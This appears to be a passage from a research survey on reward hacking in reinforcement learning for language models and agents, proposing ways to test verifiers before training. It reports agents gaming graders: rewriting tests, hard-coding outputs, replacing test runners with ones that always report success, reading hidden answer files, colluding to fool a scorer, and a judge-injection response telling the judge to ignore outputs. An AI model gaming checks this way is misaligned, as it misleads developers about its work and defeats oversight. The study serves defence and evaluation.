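An invented group of eight answers illustrates the difference. Three are correct, two give the same wrong answer (17), and three give other wrong answers. The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer under three verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct answers | Answers of 17 | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only correct answers | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
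| Also accepts 17 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Accepts only 17 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A weak test is like the second verifier, which reinforces the wrong answer and the correct one equally. A wrong key is like the third. It strongly reinforces the wrong answer and makes the correct one less probable, so unlike a weak test, it trains the policy to favor 17 over the correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi classify the errors in both experiments as ones the policy can't exploit, which is accurate in the sense that neither kind offers a trick that works across problems. But the policy trained on its own mistakes still collected a lot of false reward. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with clean keys, because the wrong answers in the key were ones it already tended to give.

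The two experiments also differ in model size and amount of training, which may matter. Zhu and Kang's model was about five times as large. Its training used about 613,000 answers (three passes over 12,769 problems, with 16 answers each), nearly 100 times as many as one of Zhang's 400-step runs. With more training, both correct and incorrect rewards can change a model more.

### How wrong answers to some problems affect others

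Zhu and Kang measured the damage from wrong answer keys on benchmark problems, where those keys couldn't earn the model any reward. Accuracy still fell, which is puzzling if learning a wrong answer to one problem is useless on the next.

The wrong keys may have had a hidden feature in common, because they all came from the same model and probably reflected its usual mistakes, such as skipping a case or stopping too early. Rewarding the final answer reinforces the whole solution, including the faulty step, which the policy can repeat on any problem. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the reasoning the model already tends to produce and gives it less incentive to explore alternatives.

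Two of Zhu and Kang's measurements fit this account. The models trained on wrong keys wrote answers that were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than the clean model's, and their answers became less varied. But Zhu and Kang didn't identify particular habits and follow them through training, so the account remains a hypothesis. Part of the loss must also have a simpler cause, because each wrong key removes a chance to learn from a correct answer.

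Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which had nothing to do with the model's habits. The model did even worse, ending 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. The rare rewards may have gone mostly to guesses. If one answer in a group of 16 matches a random key, its advantage is +3.87, so a model could learn to produce short, plausible guesses from a few lucky matches. Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

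Zhu and Kang tested errors that people had made in text-to-SQL data. In these tasks, a model turns a question into a database query, and the verifier compares the query's results with those of a reference query. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The five models tested had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the harm from wrong keys isn't limited to small models.

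Some of these errors may have recurred across problems. An annotator who misunderstands a database column might make the same mistake in every query that uses it, and a policy could learn that mistake as a rule. Zhu and Kang didn't separate repeated mistakes from isolated ones.

Weak tests for many tasks could also share a gap. If they never include an empty list, for example, a policy could stop handling empty lists in all the programs it writes. But a program that handles them correctly would earn the same reward, so skipping that case would raise the policy's reward only where the shorter program is easier to get right. The policy would probably never learn to handle empty lists, which is less serious than learning from a wrong answer key to prefer an error.

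### Wrong keys that the policy can and cannot reach

A wrong key can only reinforce an answer that the policy samples. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the policy can produce its answer and inactive if it can't. An inactive key marks every answer in the group wrong, so the group gives no training signal.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, half of them with wrong answer keys, and tracked how often the policy's most common answer to each problem was correct. At first, accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with correct and wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind.

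Yang and colleagues explain the early rise by the parameters that all problems share. Learning to solve a problem with a correct key also makes correct answers more likely on similar problems, including those with wrong keys. In their model, this help outweighs the wrong keys as long as the share of problems with wrong keys is below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much learning on one problem helps with another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, correct answers become more likely as long as fewer than a third of the keys are wrong. The threshold falls when problems have less in common or when wrong keys produce larger advantages.

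The result assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer to each problem than the wrong one in the key. This may not hold for many of Zhu and Kang's problems, because their keys contain answers that the model had given.

The later lag could mean that the policy was learning the wrong answers or that it had stopped getting useful feedback on those problems. Inactive keys also hurt performance. The model averaged 44.5% on six maths benchmarks when 10% of the keys were inactive, and 36.1% when 50% were. No wrong answer earned a reward in these runs, so the drop must come from the missing feedback.

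Yang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by correcting keys during training. They replaced a key with the policy's most common answer if that answer was becoming more common and had usually been the most common in earlier rounds. With 50% inactive keys, correcting keys raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. The policy had evidently worked out many of the correct answers despite the wrong keys.

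When the majority answer is wrong, this repair turns it into a key that rewards the error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained with their own majority answers as keys. Across three models, 21.6% of the problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way. Average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose, so it can miss damage from errors on single problems.

### Learning one wrong answer by repetition

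In a long enough run on a small set of problems, a policy may be graded against the same faulty key many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The key to one of their problems was slightly wrong, though they weren't studying wrong keys.

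The problem is to find the speed of the wind on a sail. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer key lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. At that rate, about 41% of groups of eight samples contain at least one 12.8. Training on each of those groups reinforces 12.8 and makes the more accurate 12.7 less probable.

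Each step used 1,024 answers to this problem. Within 100 steps, training accuracy was close to 100%, so the policy was giving the answer 12.8 nearly every time. A policy that trains on one problem often enough can therefore learn to exploit a grading error in it almost every time.

The wrong answer didn't harm the model's work on other problems. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. After about 1,400 steps, its solutions to the sail problem had turned into a mixture of correct working and gibberish in several languages, but its solutions to benchmark problems remained readable and accurate. But the error in this key is small, and the model had already solved most of the problem correctly. Rewarding a solution with a serious mistake in its reasoning might do more harm to its work on other problems.

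The experiments differ enormously in how many answers the policy gave to each problem.

| Training run | Answers per problem | Effect of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 400 steps | About 26 | False positives did not become more common |
| Zhang, 800 steps | About 51 | False positives did not become more common |
| Zhu and Kang, maths | 48 | Lower accuracy on other problems |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 160 | Lower accuracy on other questions |
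| Single sail problem, first 100 steps | About 102,000 | Policy gave the wrong answer nearly every time |

Repetition can't explain why wrong keys did more harm than weak tests, because Zhu and Kang's maths runs sampled about as many answers per problem as Zhang's longer runs. But Zhang's results provide little evidence about what happens after hundreds of passes over the same tasks. A policy could then learn the bug that each weak test suite misses, especially on tasks where it rarely writes a correct program. Its training reward would rise on those tasks without its performance improving on new ones, so a developer who reuses a small set of problems has more reason to check each key and test suite.

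## Agents that look for a new loophole in each task

An agent, a model that can run commands and read files over many steps, may be able to exploit a grading error in a problem it has never seen. It can open the test script, work out what the script fails to check, and exploit that gap in the same episode. A small model needs many passes over the same problem to learn to exploit a grading error that occurs only there.

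Agents that look for a new loophole in each task are the hardest case for the three conditions. Suppose a training set has 500 tasks, each with a different flaw. One folder contains a leftover answer file, one checker looks only for a report with the right headings, and one speed test relies on a timer that the agent can change. Each exploit works on a single task, so its coverage is 0.2%. But the agent can find all of them the same way, by working out how the verifier grades its work and looking for a gap, so training could turn that search into a habit.

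### From separate flaws to one habit

The argument has four steps, with uneven evidence behind them.

1. A capable agent can find a flaw by inspecting its task. Several evaluations from 2026 confirm this.
2. When the exploit earns a reward, training also reinforces the search that led to it. This follows from the algorithm, because GRPO and its relatives reinforce everything the model wrote in a rewarded episode, including its reasoning.
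3. Searching pays often enough to become more common. This depends on how many training tasks have flaws, and the evidence comes mostly from environments that researchers made exploitable.
4. The agent then looks for flaws in unfamiliar tasks too. Trained models do this in some new environments but not in others.

Searching can pay even when few tasks have flaws because, unlike a stock phrase, it doesn't replace the solution. An agent that finds no flaw can still solve the task honestly. Let s be the share of tasks on which a search turns up an exploit, and h the success rate of honest attempts. An agent that searches first and otherwise works honestly earns s + (1 − s)h, so its gain over honest work alone is

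$$s(1 - h)$$

If 10% of tasks have a flaw and honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, searching for flaws raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.46. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the gain is only 0.01. This assumes that flaws are equally common on easy and hard tasks, and that a failed search doesn't lower the reward. In practice a search uses time and tokens, so a time limit or a length penalty could cancel a small gain.

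An agent can also easily learn to search for loopholes, since reading the tests is good practice for any programmer. This searching makes exploits harder to forecast. Lyu and colleagues trained policies in which two known patterns each appeared in 3% to 3.8% of answers, and in all six runs they correctly predicted from measurements before training which pattern would prevail. But nobody can list in advance the flaws an agent will find for itself, so a developer would have to measure how often it looks for them.

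### Training on varied loopholes

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, is the closest test of the argument. They trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, in a range of exploitable coding environments, including existing ones such as SWE-Fixer and others they built themselves. They did not train the models on documents about exploits or use a KL penalty, and they used a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

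Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. In the UK experiments, GPT-OSS 120B learned to exploit the tests only when the prompt described how. The environments and training methods differed, so it's unclear which made the exploits easier to find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also reports that models found exploits without hints. Across 32 environments, reinforcement learning rediscovered loopholes that had existed in real rules before being closed.

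Yudelson and Ivanov designed their synthetic coding tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The tests ran in different ways, and their only common feature was a command that returned exit code 0 only if the test succeeded. The models learned various exploits, including changing the test data and reading the expected outputs from a file. In one exploit specific to its task, a model asked to write a compression program saved the data uncompressed in a file, returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and had the decompressor read the file.

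Most of the exploits were less inventive. GPT-OSS most often changed the tests or returned the expected outputs, and Kimi most often hard-coded the outputs. The details differ for each task, but a model can reuse these methods without looking for a new kind of flaw.

Both models also found that they could pass every synthetic task by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. This didn't become their main method, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer training run. A policy that starts by searching each task for a loophole could therefore end up with an input-independent exploit and no longer need to search.

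### What carried over to unfamiliar tasks

On tasks outside their training, the two models tried to exploit the grading much more often than the untrained versions did, and succeeded more often. These tasks included a chess environment where a model can cheat against the engine. But the models showed almost no misbehaviour unrelated to reward.

In one new environment, Yudelson and Ivanov expected a model to speed up a calculation by using more processors than the rules allowed. Instead, it did the long calculations in advance and reused the results during the timed test. However, precomputing answers before a timer starts was one of the exploits the models had learned in training, so the model may have applied that exploit rather than found a new one.

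In a maze environment, the model usually didn't search the files, where it could have found the code that calculated the reward and seen that it was exploitable. The few times it looked, it succeeded. In other environments, it tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. In these failures, the models lacked persistence in searching more than the skill to use what they found, which is the opposite of what a strong general habit of looking for loopholes would produce.

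Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of reusable exploits and a slight preference for using them. They suggest that their training may have been too weak to produce more than this, because nearly all the environments involved software engineering, a small length penalty may have discouraged exploration, and Kimi was difficult to train.

Other evidence of transfer is similarly limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, but in less than 1% of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on their number puzzles carried over to both HumanEval and LeetCode, but at lower rates on LeetCode, which is harder.

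Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of a more general skill while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without hints, on programming problems with three known loopholes, including the early exit. At each checkpoint they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong one might pass. The model's answers improved before exploits became common, and they predicted later exploitation better than the current exploit rate did.

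When Beigi and colleagues blocked some of the loopholes, the model switched to the others. When they rewarded only correct solutions, it mostly stopped using exploits but could still explain them, and it quickly returned to them when they restored the faulty reward. The model had therefore learned more about its verifier than a single trick. But all three loopholes worked on every problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model learns to find a new flaw in each task.

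### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 finished models on tasks such as analysing logs, building a data pipeline and speeding up a program. The agents worked in folders that also contained grading scripts and other material they weren't supposed to use. Thaman planted only loopholes that he considers common in public evaluations, and the instructions didn't mention cheating.

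In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. This exploit works only with that checker, but an agent could read the checker in any task to look for a loophole.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
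|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four families of tasks. Thaman notes that all of their later training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the result suggestive evidence from one model family. The comparison also can't show that grading errors taught R1-Zero to look for exploits, because there is no version of R1-Zero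 trained with an error-free verifier.

The lowest rates are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. Thaman reports 10 instances per task family for each model. Even if each instance had six separately scored steps, a single exploit would give a family rate of 1.7%, yet DeepSeek-V3's family rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones.

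All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. This fits the idea that a model gains more from an exploit when honest work is long and likely to fail. Longer episodes also give a model more chances to do something that counts as an exploit.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and moving the grading out of the agent's reach. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Moving the grading had the largest effect of any single change, but alone it lowered the exploit rate only to 3.8%.

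Despite the drop, the models may have looked for flaws just as often. Under Thaman's rules, listing a folder generally doesn't count as an exploit, so an agent that searched and found nothing could go uncounted. Hardening would still matter in training, because a search that finds nothing earns no extra reward.

### Cheating by newer models

The models in Thaman's comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents also find flaws in individual tasks. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

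The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. When it left out the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

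In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in a cyber evaluation worked together to fool the scorer. Many of these agents had impossible tasks.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports on seven frontier agents given machine learning tasks with a shortcut planted in each one, so its higher rate of reward hacking isn't comparable with Thaman's. Across the agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered that by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

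These evaluations are good evidence that agents can find task-specific flaws. They don't show how the agents came to look for these flaws, because the evaluations test finished models whose training is mostly private.

### A learned habit or general ability?

Finding a loophole takes much the same skills as finding a bug. An agent that learns to read files carefully, predict how a program will behave and try several approaches will get better at both. Even reinforcement learning with a perfect verifier could therefore produce a model good at finding exploits.

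Agents can also learn an exploit without any training on it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models tested used the exploit, often only after several games. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they learned from their context, though earlier training may have made them more willing to cheat.

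Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, found that as training went on, OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about how its work would be scored and more often searched its environment for a grader. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low. Thinking about the grader may therefore be useful enough to become more common even when few exploits earn a reward.

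However, general ability can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 completed about as many of Thaman's tasks as o3, but on the standard tasks it used no exploits, while o3's exploit rate was 11.8%. Training evidently affects whether a capable model exploits available flaws. But the difference could come from safety training that discouraged exploits in one model rather than from grading errors that encouraged them in the other.

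Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer more direct evidence that learning exploits changes a model's general behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The more the two copies' coding styles differ in the direction of the grader's preference, the more the model follows the grader.

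For GPT-OSS 120B, this gap averaged 33 percentage points before training on exploits and 86 points afterwards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that Redwood Research had trained this model and a Kimi K2.5 model to exploit rewards, and that the Kimi model changed far less. These two models are probably the ones that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. The result suggests that GPT-OSS learned more than a set of specific exploits, but following a grader's known preference is different from searching for an unknown flaw.

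### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The first copy would train with a different flaw in each task, and the second with every flaw repaired. The third would also train on the repaired tasks, but with random false positives as often as the first copy received them. This would separate the effect of exploitable errors from that of noisy rewards.

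Researchers would then give all three copies new tasks, some with familiar kinds of flaw, some with unfamiliar kinds and some with none. They would count how often each copy looked for a flaw, whether or not it found one. They would also repeat the test with an instruction to find the flaw, to measure each copy's ability to find flaws separately.

| Explanation | Searches without an instruction | Success when told to search |
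|---|---|---|
| General ability | Equally common in all three copies | Equal in all three copies |
| Toolkit of exploits | More common in the first copy, but only for familiar kinds of flaw | Higher in the first copy for familiar kinds of flaw |
| Habit of searching | More common in the first copy, even on tasks with no flaw | Equal for unfamiliar kinds of flaw |

Existing studies use only parts of this design. Yudelson and Ivanov compared their models with untrained versions, so they can't separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extra reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues included runs with a hardened verifier and with random rewards, but they used the same three loopholes for every problem.

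The copies would also need to solve the new tasks honestly at similar rates. A copy that had spent its training on exploits might solve fewer problems, and it could then search for loopholes more often only because its honest attempts failed more often.

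## Testing a verifier with empty and trivial answers before training

Developers can list in advance the simplest loopholes that an agent might find, though not all of them. An empty answer, a stock phrase and a program that exits at once take minutes to write. A developer can submit these to the verifier before training and measure how often it accepts each one.

### A constant response at the top of a leaderboard

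*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same response to every prompt. One target was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's response to each of 805 instructions with a reference model's and picks the better one. The benchmark adjusts the win rate for length because judges can favour long answers. The best null model had an adjusted win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified real model at the time had 57.5%.

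The winning response took careful work to construct. AlpacaEval's prompt gives the judge an instruction and two outputs, labelled m and M. The null model's response contained an instruction to ignore the outputs above it, then a copy of the prompt's layout with a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty outputs. A judge that treated this as the real comparison had two identical outputs to choose from and tended to pick the first, which carried the null model's label. This text alone had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8% (59.5% unadjusted). An automated search then found a prefix that raised the adjusted rate to 86.5%.

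A simpler constant response that only claimed to be accurate and complete had a win rate below 1% with the same judge. A policy could easily write such a claim during training, but it would almost never produce a fake copy of the judge's prompt by chance. The null model therefore exposed a serious weakness in the benchmark, but a policy would be unlikely to learn to exploit it.

The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the score may not hold for current judges. Later research also found that judges can be fooled without specially crafted answers, as several were in 2025 by stock opening phrases.

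### Thirteen patterns against maths verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested maths verifiers on simple patterns and trained policies with some of those verifiers. They began with rule-based programs, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average, often because of an unexpected format. To recover the rejected correct answers, they built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model checks only the answers that the rules reject.

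They then tested a range of language-model verifiers with 13 kinds of wrong answers to 471 problems. These included single symbols such as "{", gibberish, single words such as "Correct", and claims to have checked the answer. Most of the verifiers were generative, meaning they write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. The two xVerify models are discriminative and give only the verdict.

| Verifier | Type | Symbols | Gibberish | Claimed explanation | Average of 13 patterns |
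|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Generative, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| General-Verifier | Generative, fine-tuned | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
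| xVerify-0.5B | Discriminative | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The highest rate, 77.9%, comes from one verifier on one pattern, an answer that claims to be correct and mentions a step-by-step check. Other generative verifiers did much better, especially the larger general-purpose ones.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a generative verifier's written reasoning, which a discriminative verifier doesn't produce. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B in the hybrid verifier. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o, used as an independent grader, and the policy's maths scores kept rising. This result is encouraging but comes from one run with one family of discriminative verifiers.

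### Why a more accurate verifier was exploited

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to grade answers, producing R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The fine-tuned verifier was also the one that a policy learned to exploit. Huang and colleagues combined each verifier with rule-based grading to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. With the original verifier, the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, because the policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint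 from that run scored only 55.6.

The team repeated the experiment on general science questions. The training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, slightly below its starting score of 36.4%.

The accuracy test missed this flaw because its answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems. Such models rarely answer with a lone "{", so a verifier could accept it every time without losing measured accuracy. The full test set had 8,000 answers, while the policy wrote about 8,200 in each training iteration, or 3.7 million by iteration 450. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably be absent from the test set but would appear about four times in training by then. Once training reinforces the pattern, the policy writes fewer ordinary answers, so the verifier's accuracy on them matters less.

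#### What the pattern test could not predict

The pattern test flagged both the fine-tuned verifier, which the policy exploited, and the original verifier, which it didn't. The original accepted symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one and accepted gibberish twice as often. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original, but this seems unlikely when the exploit can be as simple as a single symbol.

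The published averages may hide the difference. By the break-even rule, neither verifier's acceptance rate for symbols was high enough for the exploit to spread. In the xVerify run on the same problems, the policy's mean reward at step 50 was 0.43, above the 29.5% acceptance rate. But the 29.5% is an average over several symbols, which the researchers chose at random for each problem. If the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" nearly every time and the others rarely, "{" would have earned a high average reward despite the modest overall rate. The exploit may also have spread first on problems that the policy couldn't solve.

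The two verifiers may also have had different prompts. In the accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned verifier the original question but gave the untrained one only the reference answer and the policy's answer. Zhao and colleagues found that judges accept far fewer empty responses when the prompt leaves out the question. In one published example, the fine-tuned verifier read "{" as a set containing 0.3, the reference answer, and accepted it.

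Qwen2.5-72B also looks much safer in the table than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and a prompt without the question could explain that difference too.

### A test procedure

These results suggest a simple test for a developer to run before training.

1. Write a fixed list of trivial submissions and submit each one to every training task.
2. For each submission and each type of task, compute the coverage.
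3. Compare the coverage with the starting model's success rate on the same tasks.
4. Sample answers from the starting model and count how often it produces anything that matches an accepted pattern.
5. Repair the verifier and run the whole list again.

| Submission | A weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty answer | A judge that supplies the missing answer itself |
| Spaces or a single symbol | An answer parser that misreads stray characters |
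| The same answer every time, such as "0" or "yes" | An answer key in which one answer is very common |
| The problem, repeated | A checker that searches the whole text for the right value |
| Correct format with wrong content | A scorer that checks only the layout |
| A program that exits at once with code 0 | A test runner that checks only the exit code |
| An agent that ends the task without acting | A grader that passes the initial state |
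| A known correct solution | A test that isn't working, if the verifier rejects it |

Testing seven trivial submissions on each of 10,000 tasks requires 70,000 gradings. At one second per grading, this takes about 19 hours on one processor, or less than 20 minutes on 64. Developers who use a slow or expensive judge can test a random sample of tasks instead.

The test includes a known correct solution because a verifier can reject everything for the wrong reason. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) submitted 80 faulty tool calls to jsonschema, a program that checks whether structured data has the required form. It rejected them all, but only because it couldn't parse any of the text. Without a correct example, the perfect score would have looked like evidence of a good verifier.

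The submissions also need the same answer extraction, prompt and settings as answers in training, because these may affect how the verifier grades them. General-Verifier often completed unfinished solutions, and every policy that Li and colleagues trained with it collapsed. But when Huang and colleagues used it in a hybrid verifier on another maths dataset, the policy scored 60.6, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. Their verifier prompt contained only the extracted answer, which may have left it with no unfinished solution to complete. The two studies also trained policies of different sizes.

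A trivial answer can earn reward even when the verifier makes no mistake. If the correct answer to half of a set of yes/no questions is "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" is rewarded on half of them. A policy that currently answers fewer than half correctly would earn more that way, so it could learn to ignore the questions and always answer "yes". The fix here is to change the questions rather than the verifier.

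### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 9,000 maths problems graded by rules and 1,000 open-ended science questions graded by a judge. The starting model solves 40% of the maths problems and 10% of the science questions. The table gives invented results for four of the trivial submissions.

| Submission | Accepted on maths | Accepted on science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 0% | 30% | 3% |
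| "0" | 3% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The problem, repeated | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Correct format, wrong content | 0% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Starting model's own answers | 40% | 10% | 37% |

On science questions, an empty answer earns three times as much reward as a real attempt. A policy can easily tell a science question from a maths problem, so it could learn to leave only the science questions blank. The last column alone doesn't reveal this risk, because the highest coverage there is 3%, compared with the model's success rate of 37%.

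The developer then samples 16 answers to each science question and finds that 8 of the 16,000 are empty, or 1 in 2,000. In one pass through the training set, with eight answers per problem, the policy would write 8,000 answers to science questions. About 4 would be empty, and the judge would accept an average of about 1.2 of them, which gives roughly a 70% chance of rewarding at least one empty answer. Over five passes, the average rises to 6 even if the policy doesn't start giving empty answers more often, and at least one reward is almost certain.

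A rule that rejects empty answers before they reach the judge is an easy fix. But the judge may still accept a single symbol, so the developer has to run the full list of test answers again.

The other submissions are also worth checking, because under GRPO an exploit below the break-even point can still spread if it works mainly on problems that the policy never solves. It therefore helps to compute coverage separately for the problems on which all 16 sampled answers failed.

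#### What zero acceptances can show

If a developer tests a submission on a random sample of tasks and the verifier never accepts it, the true coverage may still be above zero. Suppose that the coverage is c. The chance of no acceptances in n independent trials is then $(1-c)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest coverage that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$c = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

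With no acceptances in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that coverage is below about 1%. If the starting model solves 10% of a type of task, even 30 trials without an acceptance would suggest that the submission earns less than honest work on average. Tasks that the model almost never solves need a smaller bound. If the developer submits the answer to every training task and the verifier is deterministic, there is no sampling error, so the bound is unnecessary.

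For example, xVerify-0.5B accepted none of Huang and colleagues' 471 single-word answers, so the upper bound on its acceptance rate for that group is about 0.6%. But they chose each answer at random from six words, so each word appeared only about 78 times, and the upper bound for any one word is about 3.8%.

The same formula gives a weaker guarantee when applied to the starting model's answers. Even if none of the 16,000 sampled answers had been empty, the starting probability could still be as high as 3 in 16,000, and a five-pass run with 40,000 answers to science questions could still contain seven or eight empty ones. To bring that number down to one, the developer would have to sample 120,000 answers, three times as many as in the run itself, without finding an empty one. Showing that the verifier rejects a pattern therefore takes much less work than showing that the policy won't produce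 it. A developer who finds that the verifier accepts a pattern should repair the verifier, even if they have never seen the starting model use that pattern.

### Agents that do nothing

Some published agent benchmarks have given credit to agents that did no work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

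The do-nothing agent passed because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the airline's database in the same state as doing nothing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same weakness in tasks where the correct solution only reads the database. In those tasks, the grader passes any finished episode that leaves the data unchanged.

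If a policy began training on these tasks with the GPT-4o agent's success rate, doing nothing would earn it slightly more reward than attempting the tasks. The exploit would also be easy to find and require no skill. A more capable starting model would have less to gain from this overall, but it could still learn to do nothing on requests that look impossible.

The do-nothing agent in this test has to end the episode properly, or the test could miss a flaw in the grader. τ-bench runs its grader only when an episode ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a human. An agent that did nothing and never ended the episode would get no credit, which could make the grader look sound. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that grading one agent system's unfinished episodes raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks that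 only required reading the database.

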